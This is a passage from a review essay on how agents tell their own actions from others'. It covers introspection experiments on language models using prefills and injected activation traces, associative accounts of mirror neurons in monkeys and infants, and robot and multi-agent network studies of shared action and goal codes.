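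The model's own explanations don't help decide between these accounts. In one published example, it judged an answer to be prefilled because the first sentence seemed more poetic than its usual tone. But its instructions were to look for such changes in style, and the swap reversed verdicts without changing a word of the answer.

### Planting an intention

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, came closer to changing the intention alone. He showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He prefilled the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually answered that it was an accident.

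He then repeated the test, but added a representation of the word to the model's activations while it read the sentence, before the prefilled word. To get this representation, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for similar requests about other words. With the representation added, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word less often and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

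Several controls support the idea that the model was checking the word against an earlier state. Adding the trace of a different word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the right trace only after the prefill, while the model read the question about it. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the original sentence, to make sure the trace hadn't overwritten the text.

The trace could still have changed how the model understood the sentence. If the sentence now seemed related to bread, "bread" would be a more natural reply, and the model could accept it by working out again what it would have said. Lindsey notes a range of possibilities between recomputing an answer from the text and consulting a stored intention. His experiment shows that the model uses something beyond the words, but not how close that is to a stored intention.

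The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 among nine models released before Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of the others showed a weaker one. Lindsey describes the introspective abilities he found as highly unreliable.

### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

A model might also deny writing a word just because something in its processing seems abnormal. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) studied this sense of abnormality in Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They told the models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their network, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The injected thoughts were traces of 821 words, made in much the same way as Lindsey's.

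Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent responses and named the right word in up to 14%. For Llama the highest rates were 32% and 13%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 and 50 such trials, so a false-alarm rate of several percent could have gone unnoticed.

When Qwen named a wrong word, it said "apple" 75% of the time. If it had partial access to the injected word, its mistakes should have been related to that word. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it was. The correct word mostly appears because the continuing injection pushes the model towards saying it.

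Two further experiments support this. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to answer, it detected the injection about as often as before, but at later layers it mentioned the right word much less often. In the second, they replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the injected word, so that it appeared to have said "Bread" for no reason. This helped the model name the word more than it helped it detect the injection. When there was no injection, the replaced reply never led the model to report one.

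Some of the detections may reflect a tendency to say yes. At one of the layers where detection worked well, Qwen under injection also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. At many other layers, it was as likely to report an injected thought when asked about another model as when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore based their later tests on layers where Qwen mostly reported injections in itself.

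*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) supports the separation between detecting an injected word and naming it. It traces detection in Gemma 3 27B to features that respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress features later in the network that produce "no" by default. Naming the word relies mostly on different mechanisms in later layers.

A general sense of disturbance can't explain Lindsey's prefill result, though. An injection made Claude accept "bread" as its own only if it matched that word. A detector for anything unusual should respond to any injection, and would give the model more reason to disown the word. The prefill effect was also strongest slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1's layers, while detecting and naming injected thoughts worked best about two thirds of the way through.

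### Judging another agent's output

In the shared log from the first example, the model has no intention of its own to compare with the message "The date parser fails on two-digit years". It can still check whether the message sounds like an assistant. It might also compare how probable the message is under its own predictions and under another writer's. Both methods need only the text. The persona study presented texts this way, inside a user's message, with no record of the model having written them.

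These methods can't distinguish the model's own message from a copy's, and the base-model summaries show that even text from a somewhat different network can be mistaken for the model's own. Another assistant's message may also be mistaken for the model's own based on style alone if it is equally polite and helpful.

A model can check another agent's answer against the request if the log includes the request. It can read "Find out why the import fails", form its own idea of a good reply and compare this with the agent's reply. That is closer to action matching than to authorship recognition. If the log contains only the reply, the model has to guess what the agent was trying to do.

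Detecting a disturbance doesn't help a model judge another agent's text, because the detection depends on the model's own activations. If someone had injected a thought into the other agent, the model would see only its effect on the text.

Lindsey's method could test whether models also make the comparison for other agents. Researchers could show a model a request and another agent's one-word reply, then ask whether the model would have given the same reply. If adding a trace of that word while the model reads the request made it more likely to say yes, the model would be using its own expected answer to judge the other agent's. If the trace affected only judgements about replies in the model's own turn, the comparison would depend on the model treating the reply as its own.

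## How do animals come to link doing an action with seeing it?

An agent that judges another agent's reply by what it would have said itself is doing a form of action matching. Monkeys and people match others' movements to their own in a similar way, and researchers have disagreed for three decades about how the brain comes to do this.

### Neurons that respond to doing and to seeing

In the early 1990s, a group at the University of Parma recorded from single neurons in macaque monkeys' premotor cortex, a region that helps prepare movements. Some neurons that fired when a monkey picked up food also fired when it watched a person do so. The group published the finding in 1992, and the name *mirror neurons* appeared in 1996.

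The match between the action performed and the action seen is often loose. *Mirror neurons: From origin to function* (Cook, Bird and colleagues, 2014) describes some neurons in monkeys that respond to doing and seeing exactly the same action, such as a grip between finger and thumb. Others respond to one grip when the monkey performs it and to several similar grips when the monkey sees them. A third group fires both when the monkey sees someone put food down and when it grasps that food to eat. Almost all the evidence for mirror neurons in people is indirect, because researchers can rarely record from single neurons in a human brain.

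These neurons raise the correspondence problem that Brass and Heyes described. A neuron that responds both when a monkey grasps a nut and when the monkey watches another do so must somehow have acquired a connection between the command for a movement and the sight of it.

### How experience could make the link

Cecilia Heyes proposed that animals learn to connect doing an action with seeing it, and she has developed this *associative account* with Catmur, Cook and others. *fMRI Evidence of 'Mirror' Responses to Geometric Shapes* (Press, Catmur and colleagues, 2012) describes the proposed process. At birth, the neurons that respond to the sight of actions have only weak and unsystematic connections to the neurons that control movement. When an infant closes its hand and watches it close, a visual neuron and a motor neuron for that action are active together. Repetition strengthens the connection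 between them. Eventually, the sight of someone else's hand closing activates the visual neuron, which activates the motor neuron. The motor neuron is now a mirror neuron because it responds both when the infant does the action and when the infant sees it.

According to Cook and colleagues, animals learn to link doing an action with seeing it through the same general kind of learning that they use to connect any two events. Mirror neurons may be useful, but they need not have evolved for a purpose.

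Christian Keysers and David Perrett proposed a similar account in 2004, known as the *Hebbian account*. It uses the psychologist Donald Hebb's principle that a connection between two neurons grows stronger when the first repeatedly helps to make the second fire. While a monkey grasps, its motor neurons fire and its visual neurons respond to its own moving hand, so the connections from the visual to the motor neurons strengthen. Later, seeing another monkey grasp is enough to activate the motor neurons.

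*Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding* describes associative learning of this kind as the most popular explanation of how mirror neurons develop. It also mentions that animals might acquire them by learning from rewards.

Both accounts require infants to see actions while performing them. They have several opportunities to do so:

- They watch their own hands. Farmer, Ciaunica and Hamilton (2018), in *The functions of imitative behaviour in humans*, report that four-month-olds spend about 40% of their waking time looking at them.
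- Other people imitate them. Parents mimic their infants about once a minute on average, which lets an infant see a smile while it is smiling.
- Mirrors show them their own faces, though not every infant has access to one.
- People often do the same thing at the same time, as when they dance together or react to the same event at a sports match.

Sound may also help. When an infant says "goo" and its mother repeats it, the infant hears a sound like its own while watching her mouth. The shared sound could then let the infant connect the sight of her mouth with its own mouth movement. Farmer and colleagues say this idea needs more testing.

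If infants learn the links this way, the links for facial expressions should be weaker than those for hand movements and vary more from person to person. The links for facial expressions may also depend on upbringing. In some studies, German mothers tried to keep up cheerful exchanges with their infants, while Nso mothers in Cameroon tried to keep theirs calm. Farmer and colleagues know of no study that has directly compared the strength of links for faces and hands.

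### Why co-occurrence is not enough

An infant sees many things while it grasps, including the ceiling and the lamp. To learn the right link, its brain needs to pick out what it sees more often when grasping than when not grasping. *Contingency* measures this difference:

$$\text{contingency} = P(\text{see} \mid \text{do}) - P(\text{see} \mid \text{not do})$$

Suppose we observe an infant at 100 moments when it is grasping and 100 when it is not. In a quiet room, it sees a closing hand at 90 of the grasping moments and 10 of the others. In a busy kitchen, where adults constantly pick things up, it sees one at 90 of the grasping moments and 90 of the others.

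| Setting | Sees a closing hand while grasping | Sees a closing hand while not grasping | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet room | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Busy kitchen | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |

Grasping and the sight of a closing hand coincide 90 times in both settings. But in the kitchen, the infant is just as likely to see a closing hand when it isn't grasping, so it should learn little or nothing about which sight goes with its movement. The associative account uses this sensitivity to contingency to explain why people don't link their movements to everything around them.

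The simplest Hebbian rule would fail here, because it strengthens a connection each time two neurons fire together and so would learn equally well in both rooms. The problem disappears if the connection also weakens when one neuron fires without the other. Under one such rule, the average change in strength is proportional to the covariance between seeing and doing:

$$P(\text{see and do}) - P(\text{see})\,P(\text{do}) = P(\text{do})\,\bigl(1 - P(\text{do})\bigr) \times \text{contingency}$$

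The infant is grasping half the time, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 in the quiet room and 0 in the kitchen. Whether the Hebbian and associative accounts make different predictions therefore depends on which Hebbian rule we assume.

### Retraining adults

If experience creates these links, unusual experience should be able to change them. Catmur, Walsh and Heyes (2007) tested this in *Sensorimotor Learning Configures the Human Mirror System*, using small sideways movements of the index finger and the little finger. They applied a magnetic pulse to the scalp over the motor cortex, which makes hand muscles twitch, and recorded the response in the muscle for each finger. Normally, each muscle responds more strongly while the person watches a movement of the finger it controls.

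The researchers selected the 16 of 44 people who showed this effect most clearly and randomly divided them into two groups. Each person then completed 864 training trials. One group moved the same finger as the hand on the screen. The other did *counter-mirror training*, moving the little finger when the index finger moved on the screen and vice versa. This was harder at first, but their average reaction time fell from 493 milliseconds in the first block of trials to 415 in the last.

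A day later, the first group's muscle responses showed the same pattern as before, while the counter-mirror group's pattern had reversed. In that group, watching an index finger move now produced a larger response in the little-finger muscle. Both groups had seen and made each movement equally often, so the reversal must have come from the relationship between what people saw and what they did.

The groups were small, and the researchers had chosen people with unusually clear mirror effects. Such effects tend to shrink when measured again, but this would not reverse them, and the first group's effect did not change. The selection makes it less certain how well the result applies to other people.

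Alternatively, the trained participants may have remembered the instruction and silently applied it when they saw a finger move, which would probably take longer than an ordinary mirror response. Cavallo, Heyes and colleagues therefore measured when mirror and counter-mirror effects appear, in *Timecourse of mirror and counter-mirror effects measured with transcranial magnetic stimulation* (2013). In 14 people without training, the mirror effect was absent 100 and 150 milliseconds after the finger moved, but present from 200 milliseconds. The researchers then gave 18 other people counter-mirror training. A day later, the training had changed their muscle responses at all three times tested (200, 250 and 320 milliseconds after the movement). An earlier study had found effects of training only from 320 milliseconds.

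The matching times suggest that the trained response takes a similarly direct route through the brain, though not necessarily the same one, since two different pathways could be equally fast.

Brain scans give some evidence about where the link between doing an action and seeing it is located. *Learning to understand others' actions* (Press, Heyes and Kilner, 2010) describes an experiment in which one group lifted a hand when they saw a hand lift and a foot when they saw a foot lift, while another group did the opposite. Parts of the premotor and parietal cortex that responded more to the sight of hands than feet in the first group responded more to feet in the second.

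### Mirror responses to a triangle

The associative account also predicts that mirror neurons can learn to respond to things that look nothing like an action. Press, Catmur and colleagues trained 21 people to respond to four coloured shapes with four hand gestures. For example, some made a fist when they saw a blue triangle. The participants did 1,200 trials one day and 600 the next, just before a brain scan. A screen hid their hands throughout.

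The scan relied on *adaptation*, the tendency of neurons to respond less when something activates them twice in a row. If the same neurons respond to a triangle and to a fist, the fist should cause a weaker response right after the triangle than after another shape. Participants alternated between seeing shapes and making gestures, and the response in their premotor cortex was weaker when a shape or gesture followed the one they had learned to pair with it.

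This result alone could come from ordinary motor neurons that had learned to respond to shapes. In a second session, participants therefore only watched shapes alternating with videos of gestures. The response to trained pairs was again weaker, in both the premotor and the parietal cortex. Participants had never seen a triangle and a fist together during training, so the connection between the two sights must have gone through something they shared. The researchers conclude that this was a mirror representation of the movement.

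The word "fist" could also have linked making a fist with seeing one. The researchers reply that neurons that respond to both have mirror properties by definition, whether or not they also respond to the word. That is fair as a point about the definition, but if the link went through language, we would learn less from the experiment about how the brain connects the sight of a movement to the muscles that produce it.

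### Are the links learned in the first place?

The experiments with adults show that learning can change existing links. To find out whether learning also creates them, researchers need to study infants as they learn a new action.

Infants who can't yet walk will make stepping movements when someone holds them over a slowly moving treadmill. De Klerk, Johnson and colleagues used this in *Baby steps* (2014), which tested 31 infants between seven and nine months old. Ten stepped while watching live video of their own legs, ten stepped while watching a recording of a different infant's legs, and eleven did no stepping. Skirts hid the stepping infants' own legs from their view. Using the formula above, the average contingency between making and seeing a step was 0.59 in the first group and 0.00 in the second.

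Before and after the training, they recorded the infants' brain activity during videos of others stepping. They measured a rhythm that weakens when the brain's sensory and motor areas for movement become active. If contingent experience creates the links, these areas should have responded most in the infants who had watched their own legs. Responses increased after the training, but the three groups did not differ significantly.

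Within the first group, infants who had experienced a higher contingency showed a stronger response (p = 0.024), while the number of steps they had taken made no difference. But this finding rests on ten infants, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted one unusual data point (p = 0.097). In this group, the contingency also depended on how often an infant looked at the screen while stepping, so attentive infants may simply have learned more about what stepping looks like.

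De Klerk and colleagues point out that the training was weak. The infants took only about 300 steps, while adults in earlier experiments did 800 to 1,000 trials with a contingency close to 1. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence for or against the associative account, even though it found no difference between the groups.

In an earlier experiment, eight-month-olds played for about a week with a rattle that made a distinctive noise. Afterwards, the noise produced a stronger response over their motor areas than another sound they had heard equally often. This fits the associative account, but de Klerk and colleagues caution that the infants' own movements may have caused the response, because it is unclear whether the analysis excluded trials in which they moved.

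### The case for an inherited ability

The rival view is that mirror neurons evolved because they help animals understand what others are doing. According to Cook and colleagues, this view assumes that some ancestors of today's monkeys and humans had a stronger genetic tendency to develop mirror neurons. These individuals understood others' actions better and so had more offspring, and the tendency spread until nearly every individual had it. On this view, experience helps the neurons develop, but the match between seeing and doing comes mainly from the genes.

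Imitation by newborns has been the main evidence for this view. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that very young infants copied adults' facial gestures. A newborn has never seen its own face, and others have had little time to imitate it, so the link would have to exist before the infant could learn it. But Farmer and colleagues report that Oostenbroek and colleagues later followed a large group of infants and found no convincing evidence that newborns imitate faces, hand movements or sounds.

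This result removes much of the support for a link at birth, but it can't rule one out, because a newborn might have the link without acting on it.

Neurons that seem to represent what an action is for also lend support to the inherited view. Some mirror neurons fire when a monkey sees a hand reach behind a screen to grasp something, even though the monkey can't see the grasp. Catmur and colleagues explain this through learning. Reaching has usually come before grasping in the monkey's experience, so the sight of reaching activates a visual representation of grasping, which then activates the motor neuron.

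Other mirror neurons respond to the sound of tearing paper. The associative account easily explains these, because a monkey that tears paper also hears it tear. They are harder to explain as specifically inherited, because monkeys could not have evolved a response specific to the sound of paper.

Some theories give both genes and learning a role. Mirror links might be present at birth but open to change, or the brain might acquire them more readily than other links. Press, Catmur and colleagues argue that a useful adaptation should have evolved to resist being overwritten by a few hours of odd training, and that no independent evidence supports these mixed theories. The first argument isn't decisive, because an evolved ability can still be flexible.

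Evolution may also have influenced what infants practise. According to de Klerk and colleagues, supporters of the Hebbian account suggest that infants have an evolved preference for watching their own moving hands, which gives them useful experience to learn from. Newborns do move their hands more when they can see them. If this preference is inherited, both sides are partly right, because infants would learn the links from experience that their genes led them to seek.

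The experiments with adults and the doubts about newborn imitation make learning the better-supported source of the links. They provide much less evidence about whether evolution has helped that learning. In 2014 Oberman, Hubbard and McCleery replied to Cook and colleagues that associative learning alone could not fully explain how the human mirror system evolved and persists. Farmer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the evidence overwhelmingly supports a key role for learning, but *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* (2022) still describes an intense dispute over nature and nurture.

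### Could learned links help with understanding?

Where mirror neurons come from and what they do are separate questions. Gregory Hickok, a prominent critic, argued that mirror neurons can't be the basis of understanding actions if training can reverse the mirror response without affecting what people understand. He presumed that people who had done counter-mirror training didn't mistake an index finger for a little finger. Press, Heyes and Kilner replied that nobody had tested whether the training affects understanding. *What Else Is Happening to the Mirror Neurons?*, a review of research from 1996 to 2024, credits critics such as Hickok with making the field more cautious.

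Press, Heyes and Kilner also explain how a learned link could help an observer understand someone's action. A person who raises a hand in the street may be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp, and the movement alone doesn't show which. The observer can use the context, such as an approaching taxi, to guess the person's intention. The observer's motor system then predicts the movement that would follow from that intention, and any mismatch with the actual movement leads to a better guess. On this theory, matching the movement helps the observer test explanations of the action but doesn't supply them.

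### Keeping track of who is acting

*Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* points out that the associative account doesn't specify what mirror neurons contribute to producing or understanding actions. The account also doesn't explain how infants generalise from the sight of their own hands to other people's, which differ in size and which they see from other angles.

Most importantly, the account doesn't explain how the brain knows who is acting. Learning makes a motor neuron respond to another person's grasp as well as one's own, so the brain needs other information to tell the two apart.

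One source is a copy of the motor command, which physiologists call an *efference copy*. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy to areas that process sensation. A *forward model*, a learned predictor of what the senses will report after a given command, uses the copy to predict the sensation that the movement should cause. The brain can then discount that part of what it senses:

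$$\text{unexplained sensation} = \text{actual sensation} - \text{predicted sensation}$$

Suppose you stroke your arm with a strength of 10 and your brain predicts 8, leaving 2 unexplained. If someone else strokes your arm the same way, your brain has no command from which to predict the touch, so the full 10 remains. This is a common explanation of why people can hardly tickle themselves. It also explains why the world seems to stay still when you move your eyes, but appears to jump when you gently push one eye with a finger. The push moves the eye without the usual command to the eye muscles.

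The same experience could train both the forward model, which leads from a command to an expected sensation, and the mirror link, which leads from a sight to a command. An infant that watches its hand close can learn what to expect when it sends the command to close it, and which command goes with that sight.

The copy of a motor command can identify who is acting only if watching someone else doesn't produce the same copy as moving. Mirror neurons activate part of the motor system during observation, and if this activity also generated the usual prediction, the brain could mistake another person's movement for its own. The associative account explains how the sight of an action comes to activate motor neurons, but not what keeps this activity separate from a real command.

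The copy is also useful only around the time of the movement. A dancer who watches an old recording of herself in a masked group has no current command to compare with what she sees. To pick herself out, she has to rely on her memory of the performance or on something distinctive about how she moves.

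## Do artificial networks use one code for their own and others' actions?

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network while the network acts and while it observes others acting, and they can change any unit to see what happens. This should make it easier than in a living brain to find out whether acting and observing share a code. However, a unit that responds in both cases is only initial evidence that they do.

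### What would show a shared representation?

Suppose a robot can push or grasp an object. We record its network's activations during each action and train a decoder, a simple classifier, to tell the two actions apart. We then apply the same decoder, without retraining, to activations recorded while the robot watches another robot push or grasp. If the decoder can still tell them apart, the network represents pushes and grasps in a similar way in both situations. Training a second decoder on the observed actions wouldn't show this, because it could succeed by using different units.

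This transfer test doesn't show that the network uses the code. To test that, we have to intervene on the shared units. If the network uses the code, shifting them towards "grasp" should make the robot more likely to grasp when it acts and to predict a grasp when it watches. Neuroscientists lack this kind of evidence even for monkeys. According to *Selective perturbation of mirror and non-mirror neurons in an in silico model*, three decades of research have produced no causal neurophysiological evidence on what the different classes of cell contribute.

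The decoder may also transfer only because the two situations look alike. If both robots have the same gripper, a unit that detects a closed gripper will respond to either one. A good control includes inputs that show the same action but look different, and inputs that look similar but show different actions.

### Early models

Many early mirror models were auto-associative memories, which complete a stored pattern when they receive part of it. *Activity, Plan, and Goal Recognition* describes them as storing each action together with what the system observes while performing it. When the system later observes a similar action, the memory retrieves the matching stored action. These models come close to implementing the associative account of mirror neurons.

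Oztop and Arbib (2002), in *Schema design and implementation of the grasp-related mirror neuron system*, trained a model on the final stage of a grasp and followed the activity of its mirror units over the whole movement. They also looked at ambiguous grasps and altered movements to predict what neurophysiologists should find in monkeys. They built the model to explain the brain, so its mirror units are not evidence that networks in general develop such units.

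Tani, Ito and Sugita took another approach with a recurrent network, which processes sequences step by step. *A Neurorobotics Simulation of Autistic Behavior Induced by Unusual Sensory Precision* describes their "parametric bias", a small group of units whose values represent the network's current behaviour. One setting of these values might produce a circular arm movement, and another a wave. To recognise a movement, the network adjusts the values until its predictions match the observed movement. *Toward a self-organizing pre-symbolic neural model representing sensorimotor primitives* reports that such networks can both reproduce and recognise learned patterns.

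In this design, the same few values control what the network produces and record what it recognises, so changing them changes what the network does. But this sharing comes from the architecture, and recognising a familiar pattern is easier than matching a movement made by someone with a different body or seen from another angle.

### Blending vision and movement

Seker, Ahmetoglu and colleagues (2021), in *Imitation and Mirror Systems in Robots through Deep Modality Blending Networks*, tested whether a robot could learn a common code from its own experience. In a simulator, a robot arm pushed or grasped an object from different directions while a camera recorded from the robot's viewpoint. The researchers collected 50 pushes and 50 grasps and trained the network on 80% of them. The data for each moment were an image and seven joint values, one of which measured how far the hand was open.

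The network receives a few moments from one interaction. One encoder turns each image into a list of 128 numbers, and another does the same with each set of joint values. The network averages these lists over the moments, which leaves one list for vision and one for the joints. It then blends the two:

$$R = p\,R_{\text{image}} + (1-p)\,R_{\text{joint}}$$

During training, $p$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that changes at every step. Two decoders receive the blend $R$ and a point in time. One predicts the image at that time and the other predicts the joint values.

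The random blending moves the encoders towards a common code. Suppose each list had only one number, and the image encoder used +1 for a push from the left and −1 for a push from the right, while the joint encoder did the reverse. An equal blend would be 0 for both pushes. With $p = 0.1$, a push from the left would give −0.8, and a push from the right would give the same value with $p = 0.9$. The decoders could tell the pushes apart reliably only if both encoders used the same number for the same push.

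By the end of training, an image and a set of joint values from the same moment had nearly the same code. The network could also predict the arm's whole movement from a single image taken just before it touched the object. The joint decoder therefore worked with a code that came from vision alone, at least for the robot's own actions.

### What happened when the network observed another robot

Seker and colleagues trained the network only on the robot's own interactions. They then placed a second robot on the opposite or left side of the table and gave the network an image of it, without joint values. The network produced a sequence of images and joint values for the first robot's arm.

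In some cases, the network generated a movement that would have had the same effect on the object as the observed one. But when the robot opposite pulled the object towards itself, the network generated a pull towards its own side of the table, which would move the object the other way. The researchers call this a true mirror response. When they showed only the other robot's hand, the network copied the effect instead and pushed the object away. When they added the other robot's base to the picture, the network generated a pull again.

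To check whether the network was just matching similar pictures, the researchers examined two cases where it had given a mirror response. In both, the training image closest in pixels to the observed image belonged to the wrong action, while the one with the most similar internal code belonged to the right action. This rules out a simple pixel comparison, but the network could still have relied on a subtler visual similarity, such as the gripper's position relative to the base.

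The researchers also trained ten networks on both images and joint values, and ten on images alone. The first group gave the mirror response in all 20 tests. The image-only networks gave it in 10 of 20, and otherwise produced distorted images, sometimes with the arm missing. Training with joint values made the response more reliable. But the image-only networks can't have had a code linking vision to movement, because they never received joint values, so vision alone was enough to produce what looked like mirroring in half their tests.

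Deep Modality Blending Networks partly pass the transfer test, because a joint decoder trained only on the robot's own actions generated valid movements from images of another robot. But the evidence is only a few examples, and Seker and colleagues report no experiment that changed the shared code. The network also can't represent that someone else is acting. It had only received images of its own arm, so it may process another robot as an odd view of itself.

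### Looking inside the blended code

Fedozzi, Nagai and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Neural Processes for Self-Supervised Goal Discovery in Action Imitation*, examined how much the code reveals about an action's goal. They trained the network on the original data, froze it, and trained small classifiers on its activations to tell whether the robot was moving the object or grasping it. They posted the paper in October 2026, but it cites nothing newer than 2022, so the work is probably older.

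The classifiers did well when the network had observed the last moments of an action, but not when it had observed only the beginning. By the end, the object has visibly moved, so the code may reflect the outcome rather than an earlier prediction of the goal. A modified network with an attention layer, which can weight some observed moments more than others, also carried information about the goal when it had observed the beginning. This information appeared only after the attention layer, not in the separate codes for vision and joints. Classifiers stayed at chance for a network trained only to reconstruct its inputs, which suggests that learning to predict helps.

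These tests all used the robot's own actions, so they show when the code contains the goal, but not whether it represents another robot's goal in the same way. The researchers could test this by applying their trained classifiers to images of a second robot.

The same group reported another limitation in *Exploring Temporal Representation in Neural Processes for Multimodal Action Prediction* (Fedozzi, Nagai and colleagues, 2026), which they first presented at a workshop in 2023. Training had taught the original network to ignore time. When the researchers shuffled the times attached to the observed moments, the network still generated the movement in its normal order. They then tried to recover the times from the encoders' output. For images, the error was about 14 times as large as with an untrained encoder, and for joint values it was 19 times as large.

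The network averages its codes over the observed moments. If it ignores their times, a film of an action and the same film played backwards produce nearly the same code, so putting a cup down would look like picking it up. The code then seems to represent a collection of postures rather than a movement, which is a serious problem for matching actions.

### Similar codes in separate networks

Networks can also develop related codes without any joint training. In *Embodied Representation Alignment with Mirror Neurons*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared a model that recognises actions in videos with a separate model that controls a robot arm. They left both models unchanged and trained two linear maps to bring the models' activations together for actions with the same instruction, such as taking a steak off the grill. On new examples, the closest match in the other model belonged to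 the same action more than 60% of the time. The match was better for tasks that the models performed correctly.

This is weaker evidence than a decoder that transfers without retraining, because Zhu and colleagues used matching pairs to train the maps. The scenes also look alike, since both models work with the same kinds of simulated objects, and the control model receives the instruction in words. Detecting a steak and a grill in both could therefore often be enough to match a pair. A harder test would compare different actions on the same objects, such as putting the steak on the grill and taking it off.

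### Frog, Toad and empathy

In the master's dissertation *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, Wyrick (2025) argues that small networks can develop shared codes that support empathy. Wyrick designed a game in which two players, Frog and Toad, move across a strip of land and lose energy on rough ground. A player without energy is in "distress" and cannot move until it catches a fly or the other player gives it energy. Both have to keep moving for the game to advance.

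The network receives 100 numbers describing the game and chooses whether Frog should hop, jump, leap or help. Wyrick generated about six million game states with random play, used a fixed rule to label each with a roughly optimal action, and trained networks in 50 configurations to predict the labels. Because the networks learned when to help from this rule, their helping is not evidence of concern for Toad.

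To measure shared activation, Wyrick compared each unit's average activation when nobody was in distress with its average when only Frog was, and when only Toad was. The unit's score is the smaller of the two increases, and the Checkpoint Mirror Neuron Index averages the scores over all $N$ units:

$$\text{CMNI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \min\left(\Delta_n^{\text{Frog}},\, \Delta_n^{\text{Toad}}\right)$$

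In one network, for example, unit 7 had an average activation of 0.003 without distress, 0.054 when Frog was in distress and 0.039 when Toad was. The increases are 0.051 and 0.036, so the score is 0.036. Four of the 17 units in this network's first layer responded clearly to both players' distress.

These units may just be adding up numbers. The game normally represents a hopping Frog as 4 and a hopping Toad as 5, but it represents either player in distress as 9. A unit that adds the two codes and subtracts 9 would behave much like unit 3 in the same network:

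| Player in distress | Frog's code | Toad's code | Sum minus 9 | Average activation of unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Frog | 9 | 5 | 5 | 0.048 |
| Toad | 4 | 9 | 4 | 0.040 |
| Both | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.101 |

This assumes that both players would otherwise be hopping and that the network receives the codes as plain numbers. Another table in the dissertation gives 0.042 for Frog's distress, which makes the match less close but keeps the order. Wyrick regards the strong response when both players are in distress as a sign of a shared representation of self and other, but simple addition would also produce it. A better test would use unrelated codes for the two players' distress and check whether any units still respond to both.

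The connections inside the network also give little support to the claims about empathy. The four shared units feed mainly into a unit that promotes leaping, which Wyrick describes as self-preservation. One route to helping gets its positive input from units that respond mostly to Toad's distress. Another combines both kinds of unit, which Wyrick describes as affective empathy, but its strongest input also comes from a unit that responds to Toad. Wyrick inferred these routes from the weights and did not report testing whether the network helped less often with the shared units switched off.

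The index also peaked early in training and then declined while the network continued to improve, so good decisions don't seem to depend on a high index. Wyrick acknowledges that the network has no agency or identity and that nobody has tested the index in other settings. Some units respond when either player is in distress, but this does not show that the network processes Toad's distress as its own.

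In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), simple agents learned to keep their own internal state in balance. An agent could infer a partner's internal state with a decoder it had learned from its own, which is a form of the transfer test. Perceiving a partner's need did not by itself make the agents helpful, so an agent that can recognise another's need may still have no motive to help.

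### Working out a goal by running one's own policy

An agent can also use its own decision-making to infer what another agent wants. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) call their method Self Other-Modeling in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The agent's network takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess about the other player's goal, and computes the probability of each action. To improve the guess, the agent runs the same network from the other player's position, with the guess in place of its own goal. It then adjusts the guess to make the action it just saw the other player take more probable.

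In one of their games, two players collect coins in three colours on a grid. Each player has a colour that the other doesn't know. Both receive the same reward:

$$R = n_{\text{first}}^2 + n_{\text{second}}^2 - n_{\text{third}}^2$$

where $n_{\text{first}}$ and $n_{\text{second}}$ are the numbers of coins collected in the two players' colours, and $n_{\text{third}}$ is the number in the colour that neither wants.

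Suppose the first player's colour is cyan and its partner's is orange. The partner has an orange coin to its left, a cyan coin to its right and a red coin above, and it steps left. In that position, the first player would step left with probability 0.8 if its own colour were orange, and 0.1 if it were cyan or red. If all three colours were equally likely beforehand, the partner's colour is now 80% likely to be orange. A second step with the same probabilities raises this to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), or 97%, and the first player can now safely collect orange coins. The real method adjusts its guess in small steps instead of calculating these percentages, but it uses the same information.

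Suppose the partner learned a different version of the game, in which it had to clear away unwanted coins before collecting its own. Its colour is still orange, but it starts by taking two steps towards red coins. The first player would do this only if its own colour were red, so it concludes with 97% confidence that its partner's colour is red. If the first player then collects three cyan and two red coins, they contribute 3² − 2² = 5 points, whereas three cyan and two orange coins would have contributed 3² + 2² = 13. The first player can't detect the mistake from this calculation, because one of the goals explains the partner's behaviour very well.

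The players in the experiments had learned in the same way. Agents using the method settled on the right goal before the end of the game about 60% to 80% of the time. In a competitive game with scarce ingredients, they won about 75% to 80% of their games against agents that did not infer goals explicitly. In the coin game, agents that had only learned to predict the other player's next move predicted it correctly about half the time, but they collected as many coins of the unwanted colour as of their partner's colour.

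In a third game, one player had to stand on a switch that opened a door while the other walked through it. The method could work there only because each agent had learned both roles. Its advantage over the other methods was smaller in this game. Raileanu and colleagues left for future work the case of agents whose actions, rewards or roles differ from the observer's.

The agent uses the same weights to produce its own actions and to interpret its partner's, so changing the weights affects both. As with parametric bias, the designers built this sharing in. They also gave the network separate inputs for the two players' goals and positions, which lets it distinguish its own actions from its partner's.

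### Whose belief is it?

For language models, researchers have mostly studied beliefs rather than actions. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral 7B short stories followed by a statement. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. They trained linear classifiers on the model's activations to decide whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

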